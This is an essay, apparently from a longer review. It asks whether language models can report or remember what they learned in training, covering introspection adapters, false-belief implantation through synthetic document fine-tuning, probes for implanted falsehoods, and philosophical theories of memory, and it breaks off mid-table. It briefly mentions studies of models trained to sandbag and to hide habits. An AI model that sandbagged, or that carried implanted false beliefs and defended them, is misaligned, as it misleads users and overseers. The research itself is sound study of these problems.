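Chen and colleagues looked for weaker signs that the Reader was using the update by measuring the probability it assigned to each token of the correct description. They did this with the matching update, with no update, and with an update that taught a different item of the same type. They used four questions for each of the 200 held-back items.

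The differences in loss are in nats, the unit used when loss is computed with natural logarithms. The matching update lowered the loss by 0.2227 nats per token compared with no update. An update for the wrong item also lowered it, by 0.0972, perhaps because any real update makes the Reader more likely to describe something. The matching update therefore lowered the loss by 0.1255 nats per token more than the wrong one did.

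An advantage of 0.1255 nats makes each token of the correct description about 13 per cent more probable on average. Over a description of 20 tokens, this would make the whole text about 12 times as probable. The text can still be extremely improbable, which is why the Reader seldom produced it.

The comparison shows that the Reader's output depended on which update it received, not only on whether it received one. Comparing items of the same type also rules out that the Reader had merely learned to tell facts from habits. But the average covers both types, so the effect could come mainly from habits, which most of the successful descriptions were about. The comparison also requires having the correct description in advance, as relearning and membership tests do.

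### Why the results differ so much

The three studies asked for different things:

| Study | What each tested update taught | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | A fondness for one topic, from 270 questions and answers | A similar topic, graded from 1 to 5 | 4.76 on average |
| Shenoy and colleagues | A hidden habit | One correct guess in ten by an agent | 59% |
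| Chen and colleagues | One fact or habit, from eight examples | One complete description in 100 attempts | 2% for facts, 16% for habits |

The main difference is probably how specific the answer had to be. "Cinema" would get a high grade if the topic was "Movies". Shenoy and colleagues counted "I sandbag on math problems" as correct for a model that sandbagged on number theory. Under the Reader's rules, a description that got the subject right but missed a necessary detail would fail.

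The strength of the change matters too. A model that has learned to mention basketball when asked about food, money and philosophy has changed broadly, and an adapter may only need to bring that change out. The Activation Difference Lens relies on similarly broad shifts. But a fact taught through eight rewordings need not affect the model until someone asks about its subject.

A shortage of training examples is unlikely to explain the Reader's low scores by itself, since the Reader learned from nearly twice as many updates of each type as the topic adapter did in total. Interference may also contribute. Goel and colleagues note that an adapter could interfere with the weight change it is meant to describe, and the same could happen in the Reader, whose weights have moved away from those of the model that learned the fact. No experiment varies these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear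 how much each contributes.

### Side effects and blended models

Researchers normally choose the change that a copy must describe, but ordinary fine-tuning can also cause unintended changes. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 fine-tuned models from a public website and measured how readily they complied with harmful requests in 13 categories. They compared each model with its original and trained adapters to report whether the fine-tuned model had become safer or riskier in a given category.

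Yoshida and colleagues also changed the adapter's design. An ordinary introspection adapter calculates its contribution at each layer from the layer's input. The redesigned adapter instead receives the output of the original weights and, separately, the amount that fine-tuning adds to it. They report that both designs worked on new models and new safety categories, and that the redesigned adapter generally did better. However, the question named the category, so the adapter did not have to determine what kind of change to detect.

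Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) found in *WaXup* that an ordinary adapter had memorised its training copies within 300 steps, and that its results on AuditBench soon peaked and then declined slightly. To reduce memorisation, they created extra training examples by averaging the weights of two copies and asking for a description that combined both changes. When these blends made up three quarters of the training examples, the share of correct descriptions on AuditBench rose by 4.7 percentage points.

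The blends helped most when the researchers had fine-tuned the test models differently from the training models, for example with adapters of another rank. Boëlle and colleagues also tested models fine-tuned on ordinary language tasks, such as translation from Gujarati to Marathi. Those test models had learned from new data, but the adapter had already been trained on descriptions of their tasks, so it could succeed by matching a new update to a familiar description.

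### Introspection or a trained decoder

When a copy with an adapter gives a correct description, it could be describing itself with some help, or the adapter could have turned the model into a decoder that reads weight updates. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, as Goel and colleagues point out:

(θ₀ + Δθ) + A = (θ₀ + A) + Δθ

The same system can be described either as a fine-tuned model with an adapter that helps it report its weight changes, or as an interpreter that receives a weight update as input. The weights and answers are the same under both descriptions, so the answers alone cannot show which description is better.

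Binder and colleagues count a model as introspecting only if it has access to facts about itself that cannot be derived from its training data alone. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that their adapters meet this standard. The adapters do reveal information that is missing from the model's ordinary replies, such as a topic that appears only when a trigger is present. But the Activation Difference Lens can also reveal such information, and that would not count as introspection by the model.

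The best evidence for self-description is that very small adapters can work. In Qwen3-14B, adding one trained vector at a single layer made correct descriptions 2.38 times as common. A rank-1 adapter at a single layer performed 68.9 per cent as well as a much larger one. Neither has much capacity to learn a complicated method of reading weights, so the fine-tuned model's activations probably already contained the information in a form close to words.

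Shenoy and colleagues observed this in one copy, which had learned to add warnings about hazards and protective gear to its sentences. When they asked it about unusual habits without the adapter, the logit lens showed related words at the middle layers, but these faded before the final ones. With the adapter, the words remained strong enough to reach the answer. Yoshida and colleagues found that their adapters' judgements of "safer" or "riskier" depended mainly on what the original weights computed in the late layers, which also suggests that much of the computation happens outside the adapter.

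Other results suggest that the adapter acts as a learned decoder. The sandbagging models described passwords that came from the adapter's training, and the topic adapter could not report news. In an experiment with seven-category adapters, adding harmless role-play to the adapter's training lowered the rate of correct reports for one group of harmful habits from 40.5 to 25.6 per cent. The models being described had not changed, so the adapter must have supplied some of the expectations about what an answer should be.

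Chen and colleagues also calculated which weights the Reader associated with a description of safer behaviour, and used the result to choose 0.5 per cent of the rows in the original model's weight matrices to set to zero. The model then refused 64.1 per cent of harmful requests, up from 57.9 per cent. The calculation was meant to separate changes that increase refusal from changes that reduce it, but it failed to do so when repeated with the original model, which had not had the Reader's training. This suggests that the Reader's training taught it at least part of the connection between descriptions and weights.

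These findings fit a mixture of the two explanations. For a broad habit, the model's activations may already represent what it has learned to do, and the adapter mostly helps the model report it. For a single fact that doesn't affect most replies, the adapter or Reader has to do more of the decoding, and so far it rarely succeeds.

In both cases, the researchers kept the test updates out of the adapter's training. If a description is too specific to be a guess, its content must have come from the update, so the trace is recoverable. Whether the trace is also reportable depends on whether the adapter counts as part of the model. Ana's assistant could give such a report only if the company had added a similar adapter.

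### No tests on single conversations

These studies test topics, facts and habits, not single dated conversations. The invented news stories come closest, but each copy of the model learned its event from 100 versions of the story. The adapter had to produce a headline, not identify who had told the model about the event or when.

Researchers could apply the same method to conversations by fine-tuning thousands of copies of a model, each on a different chat, and training an adapter to summarise the chat each copy had learned from. Existing results suggest that the adapter might more easily report that a traveller had lost a flight than give her booking code. It might also rearrange the facts, as the earlier adapter did with the library funds and road repairs.

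A company's real update would be much harder to describe, because it combines Ana's chat with a great many others. Even when a model had only 52 habits, the adapter revealed fewer than a third of them. If every model copy used to train the adapter had a conversation to report, the adapter might also learn to produce a plausible one whatever the update contained.

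## Whether a model can tell a real past interaction from an invented one

A model might one day describe a conversation about a cancelled flight to Lisbon exactly as it appears in its training text. The description could still be false, because developers also train models on dialogues that never took place.

### The argument from identical text

Let E be whether the conversation happened. Let T be everything the training program receives, including the transcript, the rest of the data and any rewards, and let θ be the resulting weights. The event can affect the weights only by affecting what the program receives:

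E → T → θ

Once T is fixed, learning whether the conversation happened does not help anyone predict the weights, so p(θ | T, E) = p(θ | T). A standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, then gives

I(E; θ) ≤ I(E; T)

where I is mutual information, as before. The weights cannot contain more information than the training text does about whether the conversation took place.

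Imagine two copies of a model. The company trains one on the transcript of Ana's March conversation, and the other on a transcript that an employee made up and that happens to have exactly the same words. The rest of the data and the settings are the same. If the random choices in training also match, the two copies end up with identical weights. If the choices differ, the weights vary from run to run, but in the same way for both transcripts. Any answer, probability or activation that an investigator finds in one copy was just as likely to appear in the other. Both copies may say that a traveller's flight to Lisbon was cancelled, and nothing inside either one shows which is right. (They still have different histories, and whether that matters for remembering is a question for philosophy.)

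Under this argument, weights can still contain evidence about whether a conversation was real. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 transcripts are real, and that half of the real ones contain a typing error, compared with 5 of the 100 invented ones. A transcript with an error is real in 450 of 455 cases, or 99 per cent, and the weights could carry that clue. But if the company adds errors until half of the invented transcripts contain one, a transcript with an error is 90 per cent likely to be real, the same as any other transcript, and no better model or training method can recover the clue.

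The company must also treat both kinds of transcript alike. If it trained on all the real ones before the invented ones, the training-order signal might separate them, though the model would still need to learn which group was real.

### Implanting false facts

Real and invented transcripts usually differ in some way, so experiments should test how well models detect the invented ones. The closest experiments implant false facts about the world. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) described in detail a world in which a false claim was true. They had a language model write roughly 40,000 varied documents set in that world, then fine-tuned another model on them.

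They counted a model as believing a claim if it behaved consistently with the claim in many contexts. They tested this with multiple-choice questions about the claim, multiple-choice questions that offered both the true and the false version, and open questions. In the hardest test, they showed the model full descriptions of both versions and asked it to reason about which was more likely.

Training instilled most of the falsehoods, including invented news such as twelve nations bidding for the 2034 football World Cup, when Saudi Arabia was the only bidder. It worked less well for the most absurd claims. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve a physics problem, but rejected it when shown both the true and false versions. Whether the model appeared to believe the false law therefore depended on the question, so a single test could be misleading.

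Wang and colleagues also trained models on true news they had not yet learned, using either real articles or synthetic documents. Given the same amount of text, the models learned the news about as well from the synthetic documents as from the real articles. The content of the text affected learning much more than whether someone had written it to report an event.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested implanted beliefs more severely, using 24 false claims and, for most tests, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Telling the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer according to what it really believed lowered belief only slightly. In debates with another model that pointed out contradictions, the fine-tuned models often defended the false claim with supporting details from their training documents. Longer reasoning made almost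 no difference in a separate test on a Qwen model. A model's confidence, supporting detail and persistence under questioning are therefore poor evidence that what it describes is real.

A model might learn the content of an invented chat as fact even if a company labelled the chat "fictional example" in the training text. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) found that models fine-tuned on documents that flag a claim as false came to treat the claim as true, and that the same happened when the documents labelled the claim as fictional. Mayne and colleagues argue that training favours solutions that represent a claim as true, and that models can learn the negation but tend to lose it with further training.

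None of these results shows what a model would say about an invented event in its own past. *OP-Bench* (2026) comes closer to Ana's question, though it tests assistants with external memory. Some of its prompts use phrases such as "Do you remember" to introduce shared experiences that never happened, to test whether the assistant responds as if they had. Researchers could ask similar questions of models trained on real and invented chats. The argument already settles the outcome for identical transcripts, so a useful test would use transcripts that differ as real and invented ones normally do.

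### Internal signs of an implanted falsehood

A model might repeat a falsehood while its activations still represent it as false. To test for this, Slocum and colleagues trained linear probes on ordinary true and false statements and applied them to the implanted claims. The probes mostly classified the implanted version as true and the original fact as false, except for the most absurd claims.

In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and added 20 topics with no implanted claims. They trained each probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. They included the implanted true claims so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting synthetic training.

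| Kind of false claim | Example | Did the stricter probes detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group | No |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly |
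| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Mostly |

A traveller's cancelled flight is most like the events in the first two rows, because it is plausible and little in the training data would contradict it.

The probes' successes are consistent with the argument about identical text. Slocum and colleagues examined what one probe relied on and found features associated with hypothetical scenarios and with how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents also used more words for surprise than ordinary web pages did, and the researchers suspect that the probe relied on this. If so, it detected a difference in the writing that someone could remove by writing the documents more carefully. The probe also needed labelled examples of true and false claims, so although the investigators could use its evidence, the model may not have been able to.

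Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for signs of doubt with a Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that translates activations in the middle layers into words. They counted words such as "false" and "wrong" in the lens's output while Qwen3-8B models produced text based on false claims. After a model was fine-tuned on one false claim, these words still appeared for other false claims but not for the one it had learned, so the model had otherwise kept its ability to spot falsehoods.

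Training on synthetic documents can also make a model worse at telling real things from invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger compared the probability their models assigned to the word "real" for real things and for invented ones such as the "Ondari River". Models fine-tuned on a single false claim distinguished the two less well than the original model did.

### Recognising its own words

In March the assistant wrote half of the conversation with Ana, choosing words that were probable under the model. The model might therefore assign a higher probability to a real transcript than to an invented one written by a person or by another company's model.

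Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that each of five chat models predicted the next token more confidently when processing its own answers than when processing any other model's. They had the models answer the same 20 prompts, then ran every model on all the answers and measured the entropy of its predictions, which is lower when the model is more confident. The difference in entropy was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters, but reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token in those with about 70 billion. A Llama model without chat training did not show the effect.

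It is less clear whether models can use this difference to identify their own texts. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models tried to name which of the ten had written a text, and their accuracy was close to the 10 per cent expected by chance. Blandfort and Pawar describe the question as contested and cite other studies that report above-chance recognition. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions an experiment in which models picked the answer that seemed best, whoever had written it. Low surprise is also an unreliable sign of authorship. According to *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), one Ministral model tended to find news summaries written by people less surprising than its own.

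Asvin G. and Lindsey found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model could often report when someone else had supplied the opening words of its answer. But the report depended on temporary activations. Before the model answered a request such as "Think of a food", its activations for the user's message already encoded a choice of topic. When the researchers replaced these activations with ones from a request about haggis, the model could wrongly report that someone had supplied its opening words. The record of what the model was about to write disappears with the conversation, so it cannot help the model recognize that conversation later.

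Even if the model could recognize its own words perfectly, it could not tell from them whether it had talked to Ana. An employee could have invented her messages and let the assistant answer them, so the replies would be the model's own even though the traveller did not exist. The model could also mistake a real conversation for an invented one if a reviewer had replaced the assistant's reply before training, because the record would then contain words the model never wrote. Training on any transcript also raises the probability the model assigns to it, whoever wrote it.

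Style therefore gives the model some evidence about who wrote a text, but mainly when the text is in its prompt. When Ana asks her question in October, the model has no transcript to examine. An outsider who has the transcript and the model's probabilities can measure this stylistic evidence directly.

### Conflicts with other knowledge

An invented conversation may contradict other things the model has learned. If the airline in the transcript had stopped flying to Lisbon years earlier, a model trained on that news might detect the conflict. The model itself could use this evidence, which is consistent with the argument about identical text because T includes the rest of the training data.

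It is most useful against careless inventions. The implanted claim about gravity conflicted with much of physics, and the model could reject the claim when shown the alternative. A private event such as Ana's leaves few public records, so a false version may not contradict anything.

Training on the falsehood can also change the knowledge that would have exposed it. After fine-tuning, the probes classified many of the original facts as false. Related beliefs might change too. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a blog post on the same technique, gives the example that a model trained on the discovery of a new planet might also expect astronomy textbooks to be revised.

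A true account can also be less plausible than a false one. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising true events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and wrote false versions in which the events had not happened. The false versions tended to seem more plausible to a model that had not yet learned the news. A model that judged conversations by plausibility would sometimes accept an ordinary invented conversation and reject a strange real one.

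### Signed logs

A company could give outsiders much better evidence by having its server sign every conversation with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key could later check that the holder of the secret key had signed exactly those words. This would expose a forgery by someone without the secret key. It would not stop the company from signing an invented conversation, and it would not show that Ana had told the truth about her flight.

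The model benefits only if the product gives it the log and the result of the check, and it then relies on external memory, not on a trace in its weights. Adding the signature to the training text would not be a practical substitute, because the model would have to reproduce both the transcript and the signature exactly, and something would still have to run the check. A common type of signature has 512 bits, far more than an adapter kept of a random identifier that appeared once in its training data.

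### Source confusion in people

People also make mistakes about where their memories come from. A woman may sincerely describe a childhood fall as something she remembers, when she knows about it only from her mother's stories. Psychologists call this source confusion. A model that presents an invented conversation as real makes a similar mistake.

The inequality applies to people too, since an event reaches the brain only through the senses. But falling down the stairs provides very different information from hearing about it, and nobody could easily fake all the sights, sounds and pain. A person who confuses the two has usually overlooked or misjudged clues in the memory. Real and invented conversations both reach a model's weights as text, which a forger can copy perfectly, so the model has no such clues when the words are identical.

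The timing also differs. The fall would have changed the child's brain as it happened, whereas any trace of Ana's conversation came later, from training on a record of it.

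## Whether a trace in the weights amounts to remembering

In the best case for Ana, the company trains the assistant in April on the exact transcript of her March conversation. In October she asks what they talked about in the spring. With no saved notes in its prompt, the assistant answers that it suggested a train to Madrid after the airline cancelled her flight to Lisbon. Models trained without the transcript do not say this. So the assistant has a trace of the conversation that it can report, but it may still not remember the conversation.

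People can also give true accounts of their own past without remembering it. Langland-Hassan, in *Propping up the Causal Theory*, gives the example of a patient who accurately pictures his own heart surgery based entirely on what the surgeon said. The patient knows what happened to him but does not remember it.

### What the causal theory requires

C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher explained what the patient lacks in their 1966 paper "Remembering". His present picture of the surgery does not come from an experience of it in the right way. Few philosophers of memory explicitly reject this causal theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017). Sutton and Windhorst (2009), in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*, quote the three conditions, which in simpler words are:

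1. The person now represents the event, within certain limits of accuracy.
2. The person observed the event.
3. The experience was operative in producing a state in the person, and that state is operative in producing the present representation.

"Operative" means that a cause actually contributed to the result, even if something else would have brought about the same result without it.

Martin and Deutscher saw that condition 3 counts some cases as remembering that are not. In their best-known case, Kent has an accident and tells his friend Gray about it. After a second accident destroys Kent's memory of the first, Gray tells him the story, and Kent can describe the first accident again. His experience caused his present account, because without it he would have had nothing to tell Gray. Yet Kent has relearned the event and does not remember it. To exclude such cases, Martin and Deutscher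 required the experience to leave a state in Kent himself that helps produce his account when something prompts him to give it.

This clause still allows for reminders. If Gray's story had brought the accident back to Kent, he would have been remembering with help. Michaelian and Robins (2018), in *Beyond the Causal Theory?*, explain that remembering depends on whether a state Kent acquired in the accident also contributes to his account, not on how much information the reminder contains.

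A lasting state produced by an event may still not be enough for remembering it. Suppose an event leaves a man so suggestible that he believes anything he hears about his past, and someone then describes the event to him. His suggestibility helps to produce his later account, but all the content comes from the other person. Martin and Deutscher therefore required the state to be a "structural analogue" of the event. Sutton and Windhorst explain that such a state has at least as many features as there are details the person can relate. Many later philosophers find this too specific and require only a memory trace that carries content from the experience.

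The theory does not require the person to know that he is remembering. De Brigard (2020), in *The explanatory indispensability of memory traces*, retells Martin and Deutscher's case of a painter who believes he has invented a landscape. His parents recognise it as the view from a house where they once lived. The best explanation is that he saw the view when he lived there, so Martin and Deutscher conclude that he painted it from memory. By the same reasoning, an assistant that put Ana's trip into a short story and called it fiction might be remembering. Michaelian and Robins report Dorothea Debus's objection that people are disposed to rely on genuine memories when they form judgements about the past. The painter is not disposed to rely on his landscape in this way, nor is the assistant disposed to rely on its story.

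### Applying the conditions to the assistant

The assistant's answer in October is accurate, so it seems to meet condition 1. But the assistant was never at the airport. It only took part in a conversation, so at most it could remember Ana telling it about the cancellation. If a reviewer had replaced the assistant's reply before training, the assistant would not represent even that conversation correctly.

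The causal theory requires the trace to be "operative" in producing the answer, and counterfactual tests can miss this. Even if models trained without Ana's chat also guess that her flight was cancelled, the trace of her chat may still have contributed to this particular answer.

The suggestible man also has a counterpart in the language-model adapters of Magister and colleagues that learned to say yes to everything. Suppose Ana asks such a model, "Do you remember my cancelled flight to Lisbon?" Training on past conversations has changed its weights, and the change helps produce a correct "yes". But Ana supplied all the content, and the model would have agreed just as readily about a flight to Oslo.

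In the favourable case, the content comes from the weights. To answer "Lisbon" and "Madrid" without a hint, the model needs weights that favour those cities over others, so the weights probably have as many relevant features as there are details the model can recount. The more serious difficulty is how the weights acquired those features.

### Reading the log

Whether the assistant observed anything in March depends on what observing means. If it requires conscious experience, the assistant meets condition 2 only if it was conscious, and nothing in its transcript or weights settles that. In a weaker sense, observing an event could mean taking in information about it as it happens, which the running model did when it processed Ana's messages.

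But the March conversation did not change the weights. Its activations disappeared, and until April the only record was a file on a server. The file has the same role as Gray in Kent's case. Langland-Hassan points out that the states linking an experience to a memory should all be of the same kind. Otherwise, a chain that ran from Kent's brain to Gray's and back through what they tell each other could qualify. The chain from activations to a text file to weights also links states of different kinds.

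Training on the log therefore resembles an amnesiac reading her own diary. She may learn that she once spent a night in Madrid, and may later remember reading about it, but she still does not remember the night. Martin and Deutscher describe a similar case, in which a student burns chemistry formulas into his palm with a hot needle and feels the marks during an examination. The causal chain from his reading the textbook to his answer stays within his body, yet he remembers only what he inscribed, not what he read.

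Perhaps training counts as an experience too, since it also runs the text through the model. If so, the model experienced a transcript in April, and a model trained on an invented transcript with the same words would have the same experience, so both would remember the text but not a conversation.

The comparison with a diary understates the case for remembering in one way, because a diary summarises, whereas the transcript contains every word that Ana and the assistant exchanged. If training began with the March weights and the same prompt, the first pass through the transcript would produce practically the same activations as the conversation did. This pass would be closer to going through the conversation again than to reading about it. But if someone put Kent through an exact replica of his first accident, he would afterwards remember the replica, not the original accident.

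A better defence is that the log belongs to the assistant's own memory. Martin and Deutscher imagine creatures that can remember only while connected to factory-made metal boxes given to them at birth. While connected, the creatures remember as we do, without consulting the boxes, and Martin and Deutscher accept this as remembering. Traces can therefore lie outside the body, provided they produce the remembering as traces in a brain would. One could say the same of the log in a product that automatically records each conversation and then trains the weights on it. The argument is weak where reviewers select a few conversations and rewrite the replies, and stronger for a system like Cursor's, which can retrain on recent interactions within hours.

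Models whose fast weights change while they read avoid the problem, because Ana's message itself would leave the trace. If taking in information counts as observing, these models satisfy the clause that excludes relearning, at least until the program resets their fast weights.

### The weights, the running instance and the character

On the causal theory, whoever remembers an event must have observed it. A person's brain takes part in the experience and later carries the trace. In Ana's case, the thing that took part in the experience is different from the thing that carries the trace.

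The running instance, one run of the model on one conversation, is the best candidate for what was there in March. It processed her messages as they arrived and produced the replies. But it ended with the chat, and a separate instance answers her in October.

The weights last longer, and in October they carry the trace. But the March weights served thousands of other users at the same time, and the conversation with Ana did not change those weights. If the company fine-tuned them to produce the October version, the two versions are at least continuous. If it instead trained a new model from scratch on data that included Ana's transcript, the trace would be in a model that had never talked to her.

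Ana herself probably means the character, the assistant with a name and a familiar manner that the company keeps from one version to the next. The character could count as the same in March and October. But if its past is whatever is written about it in the training texts, as with a character in a novel, an invented conversation is as much a part of its past as Ana's. To say that only Ana's conversation took place, we have to identify the system that exchanged messages with her, which brings us back to the instance and the weights.

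Only the whole product, including its logs and the program that trains on them, both took part in the conversation and carries the trace. Saying that the product remembers fits the defence based on the metal boxes, but it is odd to say this of something that may include the employees who choose and edit the transcripts.

### One trace shaped by many events

Even if the log were no obstacle, Ana's conversation would share its weights with all the others. Sarah Robins raised this problem in 2016 for theories in which the brain stores memories as overlapping changes to the same connections. To determine whether a man remembers a magic show or his fifth birthday, a causal theorist has to follow separate causal chains back to the two events. But overlapping traces "do not have individually distinguishable causal histories" (Robins, quoted in Langland-Hassan). Without such histories, the theory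 cannot use traces to distinguish remembering from relearning, which was their purpose. Robins objects to causal theorists who accept that memories overlap in this way but leave the rest of their theory unchanged. She does not accept the overlap herself.

Counterfactual tests partly answer this objection for language models. Even though the weights are shared, the tests could detect the influence of Ana's chat on an answer that gives her booking code, but perhaps not on an answer that mentions only the cancellation. Robins's objection is therefore stronger for details that many conversations share than for details found in only one conversation.

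However, this does not restore the original theory. The effect of Ana's chat is a difference between this model and one trained without the chat, not a separate state inside the model. The size of that difference depends on the rest of the training. A causal theorist who wants the weights to count would have to accept the difference itself as a trace.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers another reply, that the pattern of activity at the moment of remembering can represent one event distinctly even though the stored information overlaps. When the assistant answers Ana, its activations may represent a flight to Lisbon clearly. But this shows only that the answer has definite content, because the activations could be the same if the content came from several other travellers going to Lisbon.

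Even if each trace were stored separately, a causal link to an event might not be enough to determine which event a person is remembering. Michaelian and Robins note that several experiences can shape one stored trace, and that several traces can contribute to one memory.

Langland-Hassan accepts that events share traces and looks for the causal link elsewhere. He compares traces to stage props that a theatre uses in many scenes. He has cooked saag paneer once, six months ago, and remembers doing so. He has made steel-cut oatmeal about once a week for three months, and although he can picture the first time accurately, he no longer remembers it. Repetition should have improved his props for making oatmeal, so he suggests that he lost something else, the belief that he had made it only once. Cooking saag paneer gave him such a belief, which now connects the shared props to that evening.

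Langland-Hassan has a different proposal for recent events. Jonah locks his door, walks to the lift and wonders whether he locked it. He has props from countless earlier occasions, but they come to mind more easily than usual because he has just seen himself lock the door. He unconsciously takes this ease as a sign that he did it recently, and so he remembers locking the door. The ease is tied to the latest occasion because it soon wears off. Langland-Hassan presents both proposals as ways in which a causal theory *could* work with shared traces.

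An assistant trained on thousands of travellers' chats has plenty of props, but it may have nothing to connect them to Ana. A weight update does not record that something has happened only once. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a signal of recent or repeated training that is rather like Jonah's sense of ease, but it is not known whether a model can use it without special training. To exclude relearning, Langland-Hassan also requires the belief and the props to last from the time of the event, but whatever the assistant has, it acquired in April. He answers Robins, but his defence does not show that Ana's assistant remembers.

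### Theories with weaker requirements

Kourken Michaelian's simulation theory does not require a causal link between a memory and the original experience. It holds that a person remembers an event from their own past when they imagine it accurately, using a reliable system that aims to represent that past. There is good evidence for the theory. Michaelian and Robins cite a large body of research suggesting that people use the same cognitive system to remember the past and imagine the future. Ordinary memories also contain material that was not in the experience. For example, people who have seen part of a scene often remember portions that were outside their view. Once a causal theorist allows some added content, it is hard to explain why a memory with a tiny remnant of the original experience should count as remembering and one with none should not.

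Sutton and Windhorst describe a case that makes the causal theory look perverse. A witness sees a crash in poor light and remembers a green car as blue. Someone he trusts tells him it was green, and he later remembers it as green. The mistaken color has the causal history the theory requires, but the correct one doesn't, because he got it from another person.

Michaelian now accepts that relearning can be remembering, so on his theory it does not matter that the assistant learned from a log. The assistant's problem is reliability. The model that Chen and colleagues trained could rarely describe a newly learned fact without a hint, and other fine-tuned models defended implanted falsehoods. If the assistant's correct answer came from a similarly unreliable process, a simulation theorist would call it a confabulation that happens to be true, even though a trace helped to produce it. A more reliable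 assistant could remember, even without a trace in its weights.

Langland-Hassan thinks Michaelian's theory makes remembering too easy. His exercise log might show that he exercised 459 days ago. He has owned the same running shoes for two years, so he can picture himself tying them that day, and on the theory he would be remembering it. An assistant that learned the date of a routine password reset could likewise "remember" it by describing a typical one. To produce less predictable details reliably, a system needs information about the event. No system could reliably produce Ana's booking code unless something had carried it from March to October, whether a trace, a saved note or Ana herself.

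On the minimal-trace view that Markus Werning defended in 2020, as Langland-Hassan describes it, a trace provides a distinct causal path from the experience to the later memory but does not represent the event. This suits language models well, because a small change in the weights only has to steer the model towards the right description of Ana's trip when a prompt arrives, and need not itself describe the trip. But the path must still start from the experience and be distinct from others, so the log and the shared weights remain problems. The view also needs another way to exclude the suggestible man, whom Martin and Deutscher excluded by requiring stored content.

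In a related proposal that Michaelian and Robins discuss, Denis Perrin holds that constructing a scene in perception makes it easier to construct again in memory, even if the person stores none of its content. Training similarly makes a text easier for the model to predict, but it can do so without enabling the model to produce the text. Michaelian and Robins point out that Perrin has not yet said what makes such a connection the right kind for remembering.

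Quasi-memory, a concept from Sydney Shoemaker, is like memory except that someone could in principle quasi-remember another person's experience. Philosophers use it to defend the idea, which goes back to Locke, that memory makes someone the same person over time. That idea seems circular if people can by definition remember only their own experiences.

Quasi-memory would suit the assistant's case, because we wouldn't have to decide whether the October model is the one that talked to Ana. Even another company's model, trained on the same transcript, might quasi-remember the conversation. But quasi-memory still requires the right kind of link to an experience. If a transcript were enough, anyone who read a stranger's diary could quasi-remember the stranger's life.

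| Theory | Does the assistant remember its March conversation? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Causal theory | No | It learned of the conversation later, from a log |
| Langland-Hassan's version | No | Shared traces are acceptable, but it acquired them too late |
| Simulation theory | Not at present | It does not describe its past reliably |
| Minimal traces | Probably not | Its trace needs no content, but the causal path runs through the log |
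| Quasi-memory | Only if a log is a suitable link | It need not be the one that talked to Ana |

### Events, facts and skills

These theories are mainly about episodic memory, which is memory of events in one's own past. Semantic memory is memory of facts, and procedural memory is memory of how to do something, such as riding a bicycle. Semantic memory can include facts about one's own life. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone has a semantic memory that he visited the CN Tower as a child, but only because his parents told him later.

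A learned habit of suggesting trains to stranded travellers is closest to procedural memory, while being able to state that a traveller lost her flight to Lisbon is something like semantic memory. The assistant could have either without remembering a conversation.

Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can have tacit knowledge, meaning that an internal structure represents a fact and causes the model to behave accordingly. Her evidence, which she calls preliminary, includes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's weights to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model then described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. Such knowledge need not come from a past event, since the researchers put it there directly and it was false. If they edited the weights in the same way to link Ana's flight to Lisbon, the assistant might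 know about the flight in Budding's sense without any contact with Ana's conversation.

Philosophers disagree about what would make such a memory episodic. The psychologist Endel Tulving first defined episodic memory by its content: what happened, where and when. A model could perhaps report all three, but so can someone who has only read about the event. Tulving later emphasised the feeling of mentally travelling back to relive it. A model's claim to have this feeling is poor evidence that it does, because the model learned to write from people who describe their memories in those words. Researchers who study animals face a similar problem, and some use the term "episodic-like" memory when an animal uses information about what happened, where and when. The term would also suit models if they could report when an event happened.

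### The proposal that episodic memory lies in the context

Li and Li (2024), in *Memory, Consciousness and Large Language Model*, argue that investigators should look for a model's episodic memory in its context, because the context keeps the order of events. They treat the knowledge in the weights as semantic memory, and habits such as ending every sentence with "Meow" as procedural memory. They argue that a date learned through fine-tuning is only a number to the model and not a genuine recollection.

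The claim that weights cannot store information about time is too strong. The order of training leaves detectable signs in the weights, though these are much less precise than a date. Still, the context fits the causal theory better than the weights do. Suppose Ana mentions Lisbon at the start of a chat and asks about it ten messages later. The instance that answers also processed her first message, and the intermediate results, which may still be in its cache, help produce the answer. Her message also keeps its own place in the sequence instead of being blended with many others, as it would be in the weights.

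This is less obviously remembering. Her earlier message is still part of the prompt, so the model may be more like someone looking back up the page. If the program has discarded the cache, it recomputes the same results from the text and gives the same answer. On the causal theory, using the cache looks like remembering and recomputing looks like rereading, although Ana could not tell them apart. The context is also temporary and limited in size, so it resembles working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once, more than episodic memory, which can last for decades.

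Chauvet (2024), in *Memory Traces*, gave a small model, Mistral 7B, a memory test that Tulving and Michael Watkins had devised for people in 1975. The model received a list of words in a chat, each paired with a related word or a rhyme, and then had to recall them from new hints. For words first paired with a related word, the estimated recall rates were:

| Hint | Mistral 7B | People |
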